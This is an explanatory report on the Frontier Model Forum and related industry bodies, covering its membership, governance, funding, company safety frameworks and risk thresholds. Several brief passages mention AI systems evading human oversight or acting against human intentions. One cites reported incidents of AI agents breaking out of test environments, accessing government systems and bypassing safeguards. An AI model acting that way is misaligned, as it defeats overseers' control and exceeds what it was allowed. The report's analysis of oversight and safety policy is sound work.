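# Industry bodies for frontier AI safety: what they do and how they differ from companies and regulators

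## What a frontier AI industry body is and how the first ones arose

An industry body for frontier AI safety is an organisation that competing AI companies form, fund and govern to work together on safety. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These companies compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but through the Forum they publish shared guidance on testing powerful models for dangerous abilities and share information about threats and weaknesses. Unlike a regulator, the Forum does not license models and cannot fine anyone.

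### Frontier models and severe risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which can write, program, interpret images and answer questions about chemistry or law. As Rijo points out in *Explaining frontier model* (2026), the label describes where a model stands relative to others, not a type of technology, so a model can lose it as newer models surpass it.

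There is no agreed test for whether a model counts as "frontier." For membership purposes, the Forum compares a model with those that have been in wide use for at least a year. Lawmakers prefer to count the arithmetic operations used in training, because that number is easy to measure and hard to fake. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations, while the European Union sets one at 10^25 for a closely related category. An efficiently trained model might therefore outperform every model in the Forum's comparison and still fall below the legal threshold.

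Companies and governments give frontier models special attention because their abilities are hard to predict before testing, and some could cause harm on a very large scale. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and on advanced cyberattacks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations agreed to work on severe AI risks. The UK government (2024) gave two examples of these risks: help with building chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability to evade human oversight. Some companies also worry that models could make AI research move too fast for anyone to manage. Bias, copyright and job losses mostly fall outside this work, though the same companies face questions about all of them.

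### What a frontier AI framework is

A frontier AI framework is one company's published policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of capability. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of them centre on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the company will do Y.

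For example, a company might publish this promise before training a hypothetical model called Heron. If a model can significantly help people with only basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, the company will hold it back until safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If testers then find that Heron adds little to what a textbook and a search engine already offer, the company can release it with its ordinary protections.

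Suppose instead that Heron gets novices past the points where they would normally fail. The company must then train Heron to refuse such requests, monitor how people use it, and tighten security around the model's weights, the numerical values that a thief could copy and run without any safeguards. It must also ask people to try to defeat these measures. It then releases Heron only if the remaining risk is low enough. The framework therefore needs a capability threshold for when these measures are required and a deployment threshold for whether they are enough.

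Heron's condition is close to the wording of real policies. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for "High" capabilities, and even during development for "Critical" ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes both passages in its comparison of twelve companies' policies. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Not all twelve policies have the full structure of the Heron example. All of them describe safeguards for release, but METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

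Writing the condition down early commits the company before it knows the test results and before a launch date is pressing. But the same company chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy, which weakens the commitment. All twelve policies provide for later revision.

### What companies, industry bodies and regulators can each do

Heron's developer can delay, release or withdraw the model. It has no say over a rival that is about to release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and it may not know how the rival ran its tests.

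Members of an industry body can share knowledge by comparing how they tested their models, agreeing on terms and publishing what they think good practice looks like. The Frontier Model Forum argues that more uniform frameworks would let outsiders meaningfully compare companies' safety assurances, which is difficult when each company defines its own levels. None of this obliges a rival company to change its plans. Guidance works through persuasion and reputation, and by giving a company's safety staff something to cite.

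A regulator can compel companies to act. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so for them it is no longer just a voluntary promise. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to Rijo.

The roles of industry bodies and regulators can overlap. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices US brokerage firms (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Such a body would move from advice towards enforcement.

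### From the White House to Seoul

The Forum grew out of events in the summer of 2023. On 21 July, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made voluntary commitments, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces from the official fact sheet. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to share information on managing AI risks across the industry and with governments, including information about attempts to get round safeguards.

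Five days later, four of the seven companies announced the Frontier Model Forum as a place for competitors to share that sort of information. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2023) set out a first year's work on best practices, safety research and secure channels for exchanging information, modeled on responsible disclosure in cybersecurity. The founders also planned a public library of tests and benchmarks. They limited membership to companies that build frontier models and show a commitment to safety, and they invited others to apply.

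The Forum's founding aims were broader than its current ones. In 2023 the four companies also wanted to support the use of AI against climate change, cancer and other large problems. The Forum has since dropped that aim from its mandates, while keeping best practices, safety science and information sharing. It has also shifted its focus from "trust and safety risks" in general to the severe risks described above.

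Some observers saw a danger from the start that companies supplying the expertise on which governments rely might also shape the rules in their own favour. Fagan, whom Confino (2023) interviewed for *Fortune*, said it was up to policymakers to make sure that industry's input did not lead to lax policies that the companies had virtually co-written. That is a reasonable division of responsibility, but it depends on policymakers knowing enough to tell good advice from self-interested advice.

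The first company frameworks came in autumn 2023, after METR introduced the idea earlier that year. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework by the end of the year. The Frontier Model Forum was still setting itself up. According to its *Publications* page, it issued its first brief, an explanation of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), on 24 October and announced an executive director the next day. The Forum described and compared the companies' frameworks only later, and published its first brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024.

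Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum said at the time that each had to show that it was building or deploying frontier models and had a record of putting safety measures into development. Six of the first seven companies to make voluntary AI commitments to the White House were now members, all except Inflection.

The next day, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies on three continents signed, promising to do what had been the practice of a few American laboratories. All six Forum members were among them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) also lists, among others, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

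The promise has some substance. In the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves, each company undertakes to do the following:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain how it chose them
- say how it will keep risks below those thresholds
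- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot do so
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025

The commitments also leave the companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments contain no penalties and appoint nobody to check compliance. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them, but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly described voluntary commitments as a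 way to set minimum standards, not a replacement for regulation.

Later events support both the hope and the reservation. Ten months after the French summit, METR's December 2025 list of companies with published frameworks included ten of the sixteen original signatories. The six missing were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Carnegie had called the near-absence of Chinese companies among the signatories a substantial limitation. On 7 February 2025 the British government added organisations to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page, several of them Chinese according to MLex (2025). METR now counts twenty signatories.

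### The Forum among other collective bodies

Several other organisations bring companies together on AI safety or security. They differ from the Forum in who takes part, what they work on and what they produce.

| Body | Who takes part | Subject | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers of frontier models | Severe risks, chiefly CBRN and advanced cyber threats | Joint reports; information sharing between members |
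| MLCommons | Companies, universities, laboratories, civil society | Measurement of AI systems, including their safety | Benchmarks and published grades |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Technology and security companies | Protection of AI systems against attack | Security guidance and tools |
| Partnership on AI | Companies, civil society groups, academics | Responsible AI in general | Recommendations and guidance |
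| AI Industry Alliance (China) | Companies and institutes across the economy | Growth of the AI industry, with safety as one strand | Technical specifications, tests, safety commitments |

MLCommons runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for buyers and developers of AI systems. It sends a chat system thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard, half of them secret so that developers cannot train for the test, and counts the answers that break the rules. MLCommons then compares the count with a reference system's. A grade of "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference system, and "Excellent" means violations in fewer than 0.1% of answers. By 2026 it had benchmarked 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but Stanford HAI's *AI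 Index Report 2026* (2026) records that every model tested did worse under deliberate attack. The safety benchmark covers only exchanges of one prompt and one answer. It can show how often a chatbot says something it should not, but not whether the chatbot would guide a determined novice through weeks of laboratory work, which is the sort of question a frontier framework has to answer. All six Forum members have had people in the MLCommons working group, so the companies evidently treat the two efforts as complementary.

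Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, before the Forum existed. It includes civil society groups alongside the companies, which the Forum does not. The Coalition for Secure AI, formed in 2024, has a narrower focus on the security of AI systems, which overlaps with the Forum's work on protecting model weights. Another group of technology companies formed an Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported.

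China's AI Industry Alliance fits the definition of an industry body only loosely, because the state helps to steer it. It had 1,439 members and 45 working groups in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), and a former vice-minister of industry chairs its strategic committee. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, runs its secretariat. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026) describes the alliance as a link between industry and the ministry.

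In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the Alliance's safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says that such Chinese pledges largely mirror those of companies elsewhere, and they do on safety teams, testing before release and transparency. But in the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), signatories are asked to define "realistic" risk baselines and do not promise to withhold a model that exceeds them. That promise is the strongest part of the Seoul commitments. An expanded version of July 2025, which Secrss (2025) reprints, adds commitments on international cooperation and on the misuse of frontier systems in high-risk settings, but still no promise to withhold a model.

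The Chinese effort includes testing by someone other than the developer. CAICT works with the Alliance to recruit companies for safety evaluations. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating two as high risk and nine as medium. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that CAICT has anonymised most of its reported results. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, with certificates to follow.

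The Forum is the main case among these bodies because it alone combines a small membership of leading developers, a focus on severe risks and a long published record. By the end of July 2026 it had issued eighteen briefs and five technical reports, most of them about how to carry out the steps of a frontier framework. Its members also write their own frameworks, so readers can compare the Forum's advice with what each company has promised to do. In October 2026 the Forum still had only six members, all American, and did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, so its guidance reflects what those six companies have been willing to say together.

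## Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, who controls it and who pays

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum appoint its board and pay for its work. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it day to day with a small staff.

### Legal form and board

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such an organisation exists to advance a common interest of its members, whereas a 501(c)(3) charity must serve the public. The Forum says it nevertheless provides public benefits related to AI safety and security.

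Each voting member has the right to appoint one director, according to the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which Siviq reproduces. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members:

| Company | Director | Position at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director, Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
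| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

At least four of the six work on policy or public affairs, judging by their titles. That is common in trade associations, since policy staff usually deal with other companies and governments. The engineers and scientists who test models presumably contribute through the Forum's working groups instead.

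The Forum's first tax return reports five voting directors, apparently Meserole and one person from each of the four founding companies. It classes four of them as independent. On this form, that means roughly that a director takes no pay from the organisation, so the four qualified even though the AI companies had appointed them. Each of the four worked about an hour a week for the Forum.

The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. Four workstreams, on biology, cyber capabilities, the security of AI systems and frontier AI frameworks, produce most of the published guidance. Research grants support the scientific mandate. Under the information-sharing mandate, the members signed an agreement in March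 2025 to exchange information about threats and weaknesses.

### The rule against lobbying

US tax law sets no general limit on lobbying by a 501(c)(6) organisation, but the Forum has a policy against lobbying. Its tax return is consistent with that policy. The Forum reported spending $2,000 or less on in-house lobbying, which could mean a small sum or nothing.

The rule still lets the Forum take part in policy debates. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it sent five sets of comments to US government bodies, on subjects from biological models to the security of AI agents. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information-sharing channels before creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control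 law allows companies to share. Both requests are reasonable, but they are policy preferences, and the Forum's members would benefit from them. The members can also lobby in their own names.

### Money and staff

In the year to June 2024 the Forum took in $2,001,096, of which $2 million was membership dues. It spent $1,026,420, including about $402,000 on salaries and benefits, $202,000 on legal fees, $165,000 on advertising and $74,000 on travel. Almost half of its income was left over. The Forum was barely operating for much of that year. Meserole started in October 2023, and the first employee under him started in March 2024. No independent auditor examined the accounts.

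Income rose to $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Programmes made up 55% to 61% of spending in each of the two years, and administration made up most of the rest.

The annual report does not give the membership fee, but it may be a flat $500,000 per company. That would fit the $2 million that four founders paid in the first year and the $3 million that six members would have paid in the second. (Amazon and Meta joined about six weeks before the first year ended, so they may have paid little or nothing towards it.) If so, no company has more financial influence than another, but any one of them could remove a sixth of the Forum's income by leaving. The fee is trivial for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI, and they depend on the Forum's services far less than it depends on their money.

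### What a company must show to join

The admission criteria on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page amount to five conditions. A company must provide:

- evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale
- a public acknowledgement that these models pose risks to public safety and to society, with published guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks
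- evidence of safety reviews throughout a model's life that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment"
- evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of frontier AI's effects on society
- a commitment to take part in the Forum's activities and to fund its safety work for at least three years

The condition on safety reviews comes closest to restricting what a company does with its models, but an applicant has to show only that its reviews could delay a release. It need not show that they ever have, or say how much risk would lead to a delay. The page also requires published guidelines but sets no standard for what they must contain.

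The Forum's public criteria are also conditions for entry. They include no procedure for checking whether members still meet them and no rule for expelling a member that does not. The bylaws may well provide for expulsion, as those of membership organisations often do. But an outsider can conclude from the membership list only that a company satisfied the Forum when it joined. A member that later weakened its own promise to pause development would break no published Forum rule.

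### How far behind the leader a company can be

The first condition depends on how the Forum defines a frontier model. For membership, it means a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. It doesn't have to outperform newer ones. The comparison can use a range of ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

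Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, gives a sense of how much room this leaves, though the Forum does not use it. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025, scores 154 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. In autumn 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166. According to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had moved to the top by November. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174.

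Suppose a company applies in December 2026 with a model that scores 155. The model beats Gemini 3 Pro, so the company qualifies on this measure, although its model is 19 points behind the leader. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, 19 points is about 16 months of progress. Because the rule sets the permitted lag in time, a qualifying company can be further behind in capability when the leaders improve faster than usual.

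These figures are approximate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI changed its statistical method in 2026, and scores from different dates may not be exactly comparable. A single index also hides differences between subjects. When Lee compared the leading models, GPT-6 Astra had the record score in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. The Forum's definition does not specify which benchmarks count or how many a model must win, which leaves room for judgement about a company that is strong in one area and weak in another.

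The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art to include more companies that could contribute to its work.

### Members and absentees

So far the broad definition has not brought in new members. Meserole listed the same six member companies to Congress in June 2026. As of September, the Frontier Model Forum's list of announcements showed that no company had joined since Amazon and Meta in May 2024, and showed no departures.

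The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, released in November 2026, includes statements from executives at five of the six companies, all but Meta. Meta's absence is weak evidence of anything, since a company may decline to comment for many reasons. If Meta accepted the three-year funding condition when it joined, its commitment also runs until May 2027.

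Notable non-members include xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and every Chinese developer. The Forum does not mention rejected applications in its announcements, so it is hard to tell whether a company was refused or never applied, though the published criteria allow some guesses.

xAI looks eligible on the first two conditions. Its models have come well within a year of the leaders, and it has published a frontier AI framework, one of the twelve that METR compared. Nvidia has a framework too, though its main business is selling the chips on which other companies train their models. Mistral and Zhipu were in a weaker position at the end of 2025, since neither was on METR's list of companies with published frameworks.

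Nvidia and Mistral cooperate with other developers outside the Forum. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* describes a group that Nvidia recruited to develop open frontier models, starting with one that Nvidia is building with Mistral. The coalition exists to produce models, so it does not replace the Forum's safety work. A preference for open models does not seem to rule out membership of the Forum, since Meta had released the weights of its Llama models before it joined.

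For Chinese developers, the obstacles to joining are mostly political. The membership criteria don't include nationality, but Meserole warned in his testimony that foreign rivals could speed up their own AI programmes through adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more powerful one against its provider's terms. He noted in a footnote that DeepSeek has been accused of doing this to American models. A Chinese company would therefore be joining an organisation that regards some Chinese developers as a source of the threats its members discuss. Export control law would be a further complication, since the Forum already wants guidance on how it applies to information sharing within the industry.

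### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum supports outside research mainly through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that began in late 2023. Its donors are the four founding companies, three philanthropic organisations (Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation) and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and investor who helped create Skype. Amazon and Meta are not listed as donors. The Forum's annual report does not include the amount each donor gave.

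The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI systems. A second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. The average grant rose from about $330,000 to about $470,000. The Forum puts total allocations at more than $10 million, which would leave less than $2 million of the original sum. It plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research.

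Two of the grants paid for tests of the kind that frontier frameworks need. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with original micrographs and photographs. The questions test whether a model can help someone work out what went wrong in a virus experiment, which is practical knowledge that a novice would struggle to get from a textbook. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which follow the stages of a possible biological attack. When the annual report came out, the prompts had not yet been reviewed to determine whether publishing them would be dangerous.

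The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund at first, which fits with the Forum's first tax return showing no grants. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund. The second round of grants was the first that the Forum itself awarded. The change did not necessarily bias the choice of projects, but it removed a layer of separation between the companies and the researchers who develop tests for their models.

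### The conflict of interest

The obvious objection is that the companies whose models need scrutiny appoint the directors, pay the Forum's bills and, through the board, now oversee the fund for outside research. If good practice in some area would be expensive for all six companies, for example because it would delay releases, none of their representatives would have a commercial reason to press for guidance recommending it. The Forum might then publish a vague report on the subject or none at all, and outsiders would find it hard to notice that a report was missing.

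The Forum's tax return describes a conflict-of-interest policy. Directors sign a statement every year that they have read the policy and will comply, and some must disclose financial interests and family relationships. This would help to catch a director who steered a contract to a relative, but the description suggests that the policy does little about a director who favours an employer's interests, since the employer chose that person to represent it.

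In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum said it would set up an advisory board over the coming months, with members from diverse backgrounds, to guide its strategy and priorities. The Forum's current account of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board.

The Forum answers that it needs its members' technical and operational expertise. Meserole told Congress that he took the job because he believed society would need trusted channels for passing information about powerful models from industry to the public and policymakers. This argument is strong because much of the knowledge about how safeguards fail, or what a biology evaluation can detect, exists only inside the companies that build the models. They are probably more willing to share it through an organisation they control. Outsiders also have some influence on the Forum's guidance. Its biology working group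 brought together experts from inside and outside the member companies, and their meetings informed three of its briefs.

But expertise is a stronger reason for company specialists to write much of the guidance than for their employers to choose the whole board. The Forum could keep its working groups and add a few outside directors, or create the advisory board it once planned, and lose very little technical knowledge.

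How serious the problem is depends on the organisation's powers. The Forum only gives advice, which governments and independent researchers can compare with other evidence and reject. In September 2026, Stan reported, Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised the idea. Those criticisms apply more strongly to SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Its organisers have reportedly considered several well-known people as chief executive, but a respected chief executive would still answer to whoever appoints the board.

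## Which risks the members single out and where they set thresholds

A company's frontier framework covers only a few of the dozens of risks the company may worry about from a powerful model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) explains how the six members choose those few and decide when a model needs extra precautions. It surveys what the members were already doing, so it describes common practice more than it sets rules.

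### Four features of an extreme risk

The Forum considers a frontier framework especially useful for risks that share four features:

- The model adds to the risk. It makes harm easier than existing tools such as search engines do, for example by letting low-skilled people build weapons that previously only well-resourced states could build.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, seriously hurting many people or causing tens of billions of dollars in damage.
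- There is a credible path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- The harm could happen very fast or be impossible to reverse, which leaves too little time to respond.

These features explain why companies would want to prepare before a release. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, whereas a developer can find and correct the fault in a model that screens job applicants unfairly, even if the model has already hurt many people.

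The boundaries are less clear. The Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard figure for severity. For comparison, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, which counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. Developers find it even harder to judge how credible a risk is, because they have little evidence about how AI might lead to such harm and have to anticipate future models' capabilities.

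Members also include some risks that don't fit the list neatly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) includes Meta's threshold for widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Fraud can do enormous damage, but the damage usually builds up over many separate thefts, so banks and police have time to react.

### Three domains, one of them less settled

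The Frontier Model Forum found emerging agreement that frameworks should cover CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Autonomous behaviour includes AI systems that act against human intentions, and systems that automate AI research so fully that progress outpaces any attempt to govern it.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, every member's framework covers "two or more" of these domains, so a framework could leave one out. If one does, the missing domain is probably autonomous behaviour. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists thresholds for biological or wider CBRN threats at all six companies, and by February 2026 all six frameworks also identified cyber threats as a key risk.

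The Forum's explanation is that autonomous behaviour is an entirely new kind of risk. Analysts can study the history of weapons and cyberattacks, but in June 2025 they had no established methods for assessing an AI system that pursues its own objectives. That was a fair reason for caution, but by August 2024 METR had already found thresholds for autonomous replication or automated AI research in some companies' policies.

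The explanation has also weakened over time. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. None was a catastrophe, but they give developers cases to study. Yet the Forum's *Annual Report* lists no workstream on autonomous behaviour, and the Forum's publications up to September 2026 include no paper on thresholds for it. Members can, however, warn each other about model autonomy, which they include among their capabilities of concern.

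### Threat modelling

Companies use threat modelling to work out who might cause severe harm with a model, how they would do it and what help they would need. Analysts can start from a feared outcome, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, and ask how a model could contribute. They can also start from something a model does well and ask how people could misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining both approaches. Analysts then fill in the details using expert surveys, forecasts, workshops, simulated crises and the history of similar technologies.

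The most useful result is a list of bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers usually fail or need rare expertise. A model that helps only with steps that were already easy adds little risk, but one that removes a bottleneck may add a lot. The company can then test whether its model removes any of these bottlenecks and concentrate its safeguards there.

For cyber threats, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write down their assumptions about an attacker's skills, tools and resources, and to map each scenario onto the stages of an attack that security specialists recognise. It suggests learning from disasters such as the Morris worm of 1988 and the NotPetya malware of 2017. It also says companies should revise their threat models as attackers change their methods.

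Threat modelling makes a vague fear specific enough for a company to test, but it can miss paths to harm that nobody has imagined. To make this less likely, some developers study how people use released models and consult experts outside the current domains. They can then check any new risk against the four features.

### From a capability threshold to a deployment threshold

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, it must meet a deployment threshold before the company releases it or trains it further.

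Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model discussed earlier, identifies automated attacks on company networks as a risk in its threat modelling, alongside biological weapons. It sets a capability threshold that requires further safeguards if Heron can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. In tests without safeguards, Heron does so several times.

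Heron has now crossed the capability threshold, so the company has to examine the risk more closely and probably add protections. Crossing the threshold doesn't mean that Heron will cause harm or that the company must abandon it. For the deployment threshold, the company weighs Heron's abilities, how well the safeguards are likely to work, and how well society could withstand misuse.

The company concludes that it can offer Heron as an online service with acceptable remaining risk, because it can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and give network defenders access first. It decides against publishing Heron's weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards and the company could not withdraw the model. Heron has the same abilities in both cases, but only the online service passes the deployment threshold. Meta's framework accounts for this difference by assessing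 risk separately for closed, limited and open-weight releases.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that this sequence keeps companies from building expensive safeguards too early or starting on them too late. That is a real advantage, but the two thresholds are not equally firm. Whether Heron can break into a network is mostly a factual question, while deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough takes judgement, and the members' policies describe that standard in words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriately."

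### Fixed baselines, marginal risk and risk creep

To say that a model increases risk, a company needs something to compare it with. It can use a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools available in 2023. Or it can assess marginal risk, which compares the model with what people can do now, including with other companies' models. (Some researchers use "marginal risk" for both. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* treats a past year as one of several possible baselines for it.)

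A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could make a company hold back a model even when a rival already offers the same dangerous ability with weaker safeguards. Holding the model back would then do little to protect the public. A fixed baseline also doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. Marginal risk avoids these problems, and GovAI calls it a sensible approach in general. Its main weakness is what the Forum calls "risk creep," in which many small increases add up to a large one.

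Here is an example with invented numbers. Five companies release models, each more capable than the last. Each model adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, compared with the tools and models already available. Every company has promised not to release a model that adds more than 0.5 points.

| Model | Risk added to what already exists | Total added since the starting year | Result with marginal risk | Result with a fixed baseline |
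|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 points | 0.4 points | Under the limit | Under the limit |
| Second | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | Under the limit | Over the limit |
| Third | 0.4 points | 1.2 points | Under the limit | Over the limit |
| Fourth | 0.4 points | 1.6 points | Under the limit | Over the limit |
| Fifth | 0.4 points | 2.0 points | Under the limit | Over the limit |

Every company keeps its promise, but the yearly risk rises by 2 points, four times the limit. If the risk stayed at that level for ten years, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 18%, compared with about 4% with only the first model. With a fixed baseline, the companies would have seen the problem at the second model.

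If one careless developer released an unprotected model that added 3 points of risk, other companies could match its abilities and report almost no marginal risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also take into account models they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly because it thinks the others will. The paper recommends expressing any increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

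Outsiders can't always tell which comparison a company is making. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' policies are inconsistent in specifying a baseline. Some policies also allow a company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's approach for making the company's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

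The Frontier Model Forum leaves the choice of baseline open. It suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would stop a company from falling behind its rivals on safety, but it would not stop risk creep, because the standard itself could decline.

Using both baselines might work better. A company could consider marginal risk when deciding about a particular model, while someone else tracked the total increase in risk since a fixed year. The Frontier Model Forum accepts part of the case for this in its biosafety brief, which says that a fixed year can reveal dangerous increases that a moving baseline would hide. The Forum would be a natural place to keep the total, since no single company sees all of its rivals' test results.

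### Biology: agreement on the question

The members agree most clearly on biology. All six had a threshold based on roughly the same criterion, which was whether the model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift."

Crossing this threshold is mainly a reason to investigate further or add safeguards. Information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. Some members therefore ask whether people could reliably do the work in practice, as well as whether a model can explain it.

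The members have not agreed on what "significantly" means. Suppose a trial uses a harmless laboratory task as a stand-in for a dangerous one, and 6 of 100 novices complete it without the model, compared with 12 of 100 with it. One company could say that the model doubles the success rate, while another could say that it helps only 6 people in 100 and that most novices still fail. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. "Significant" uplift does not meet that standard, and the Forum itself says that it would be useful to agree on a definition.

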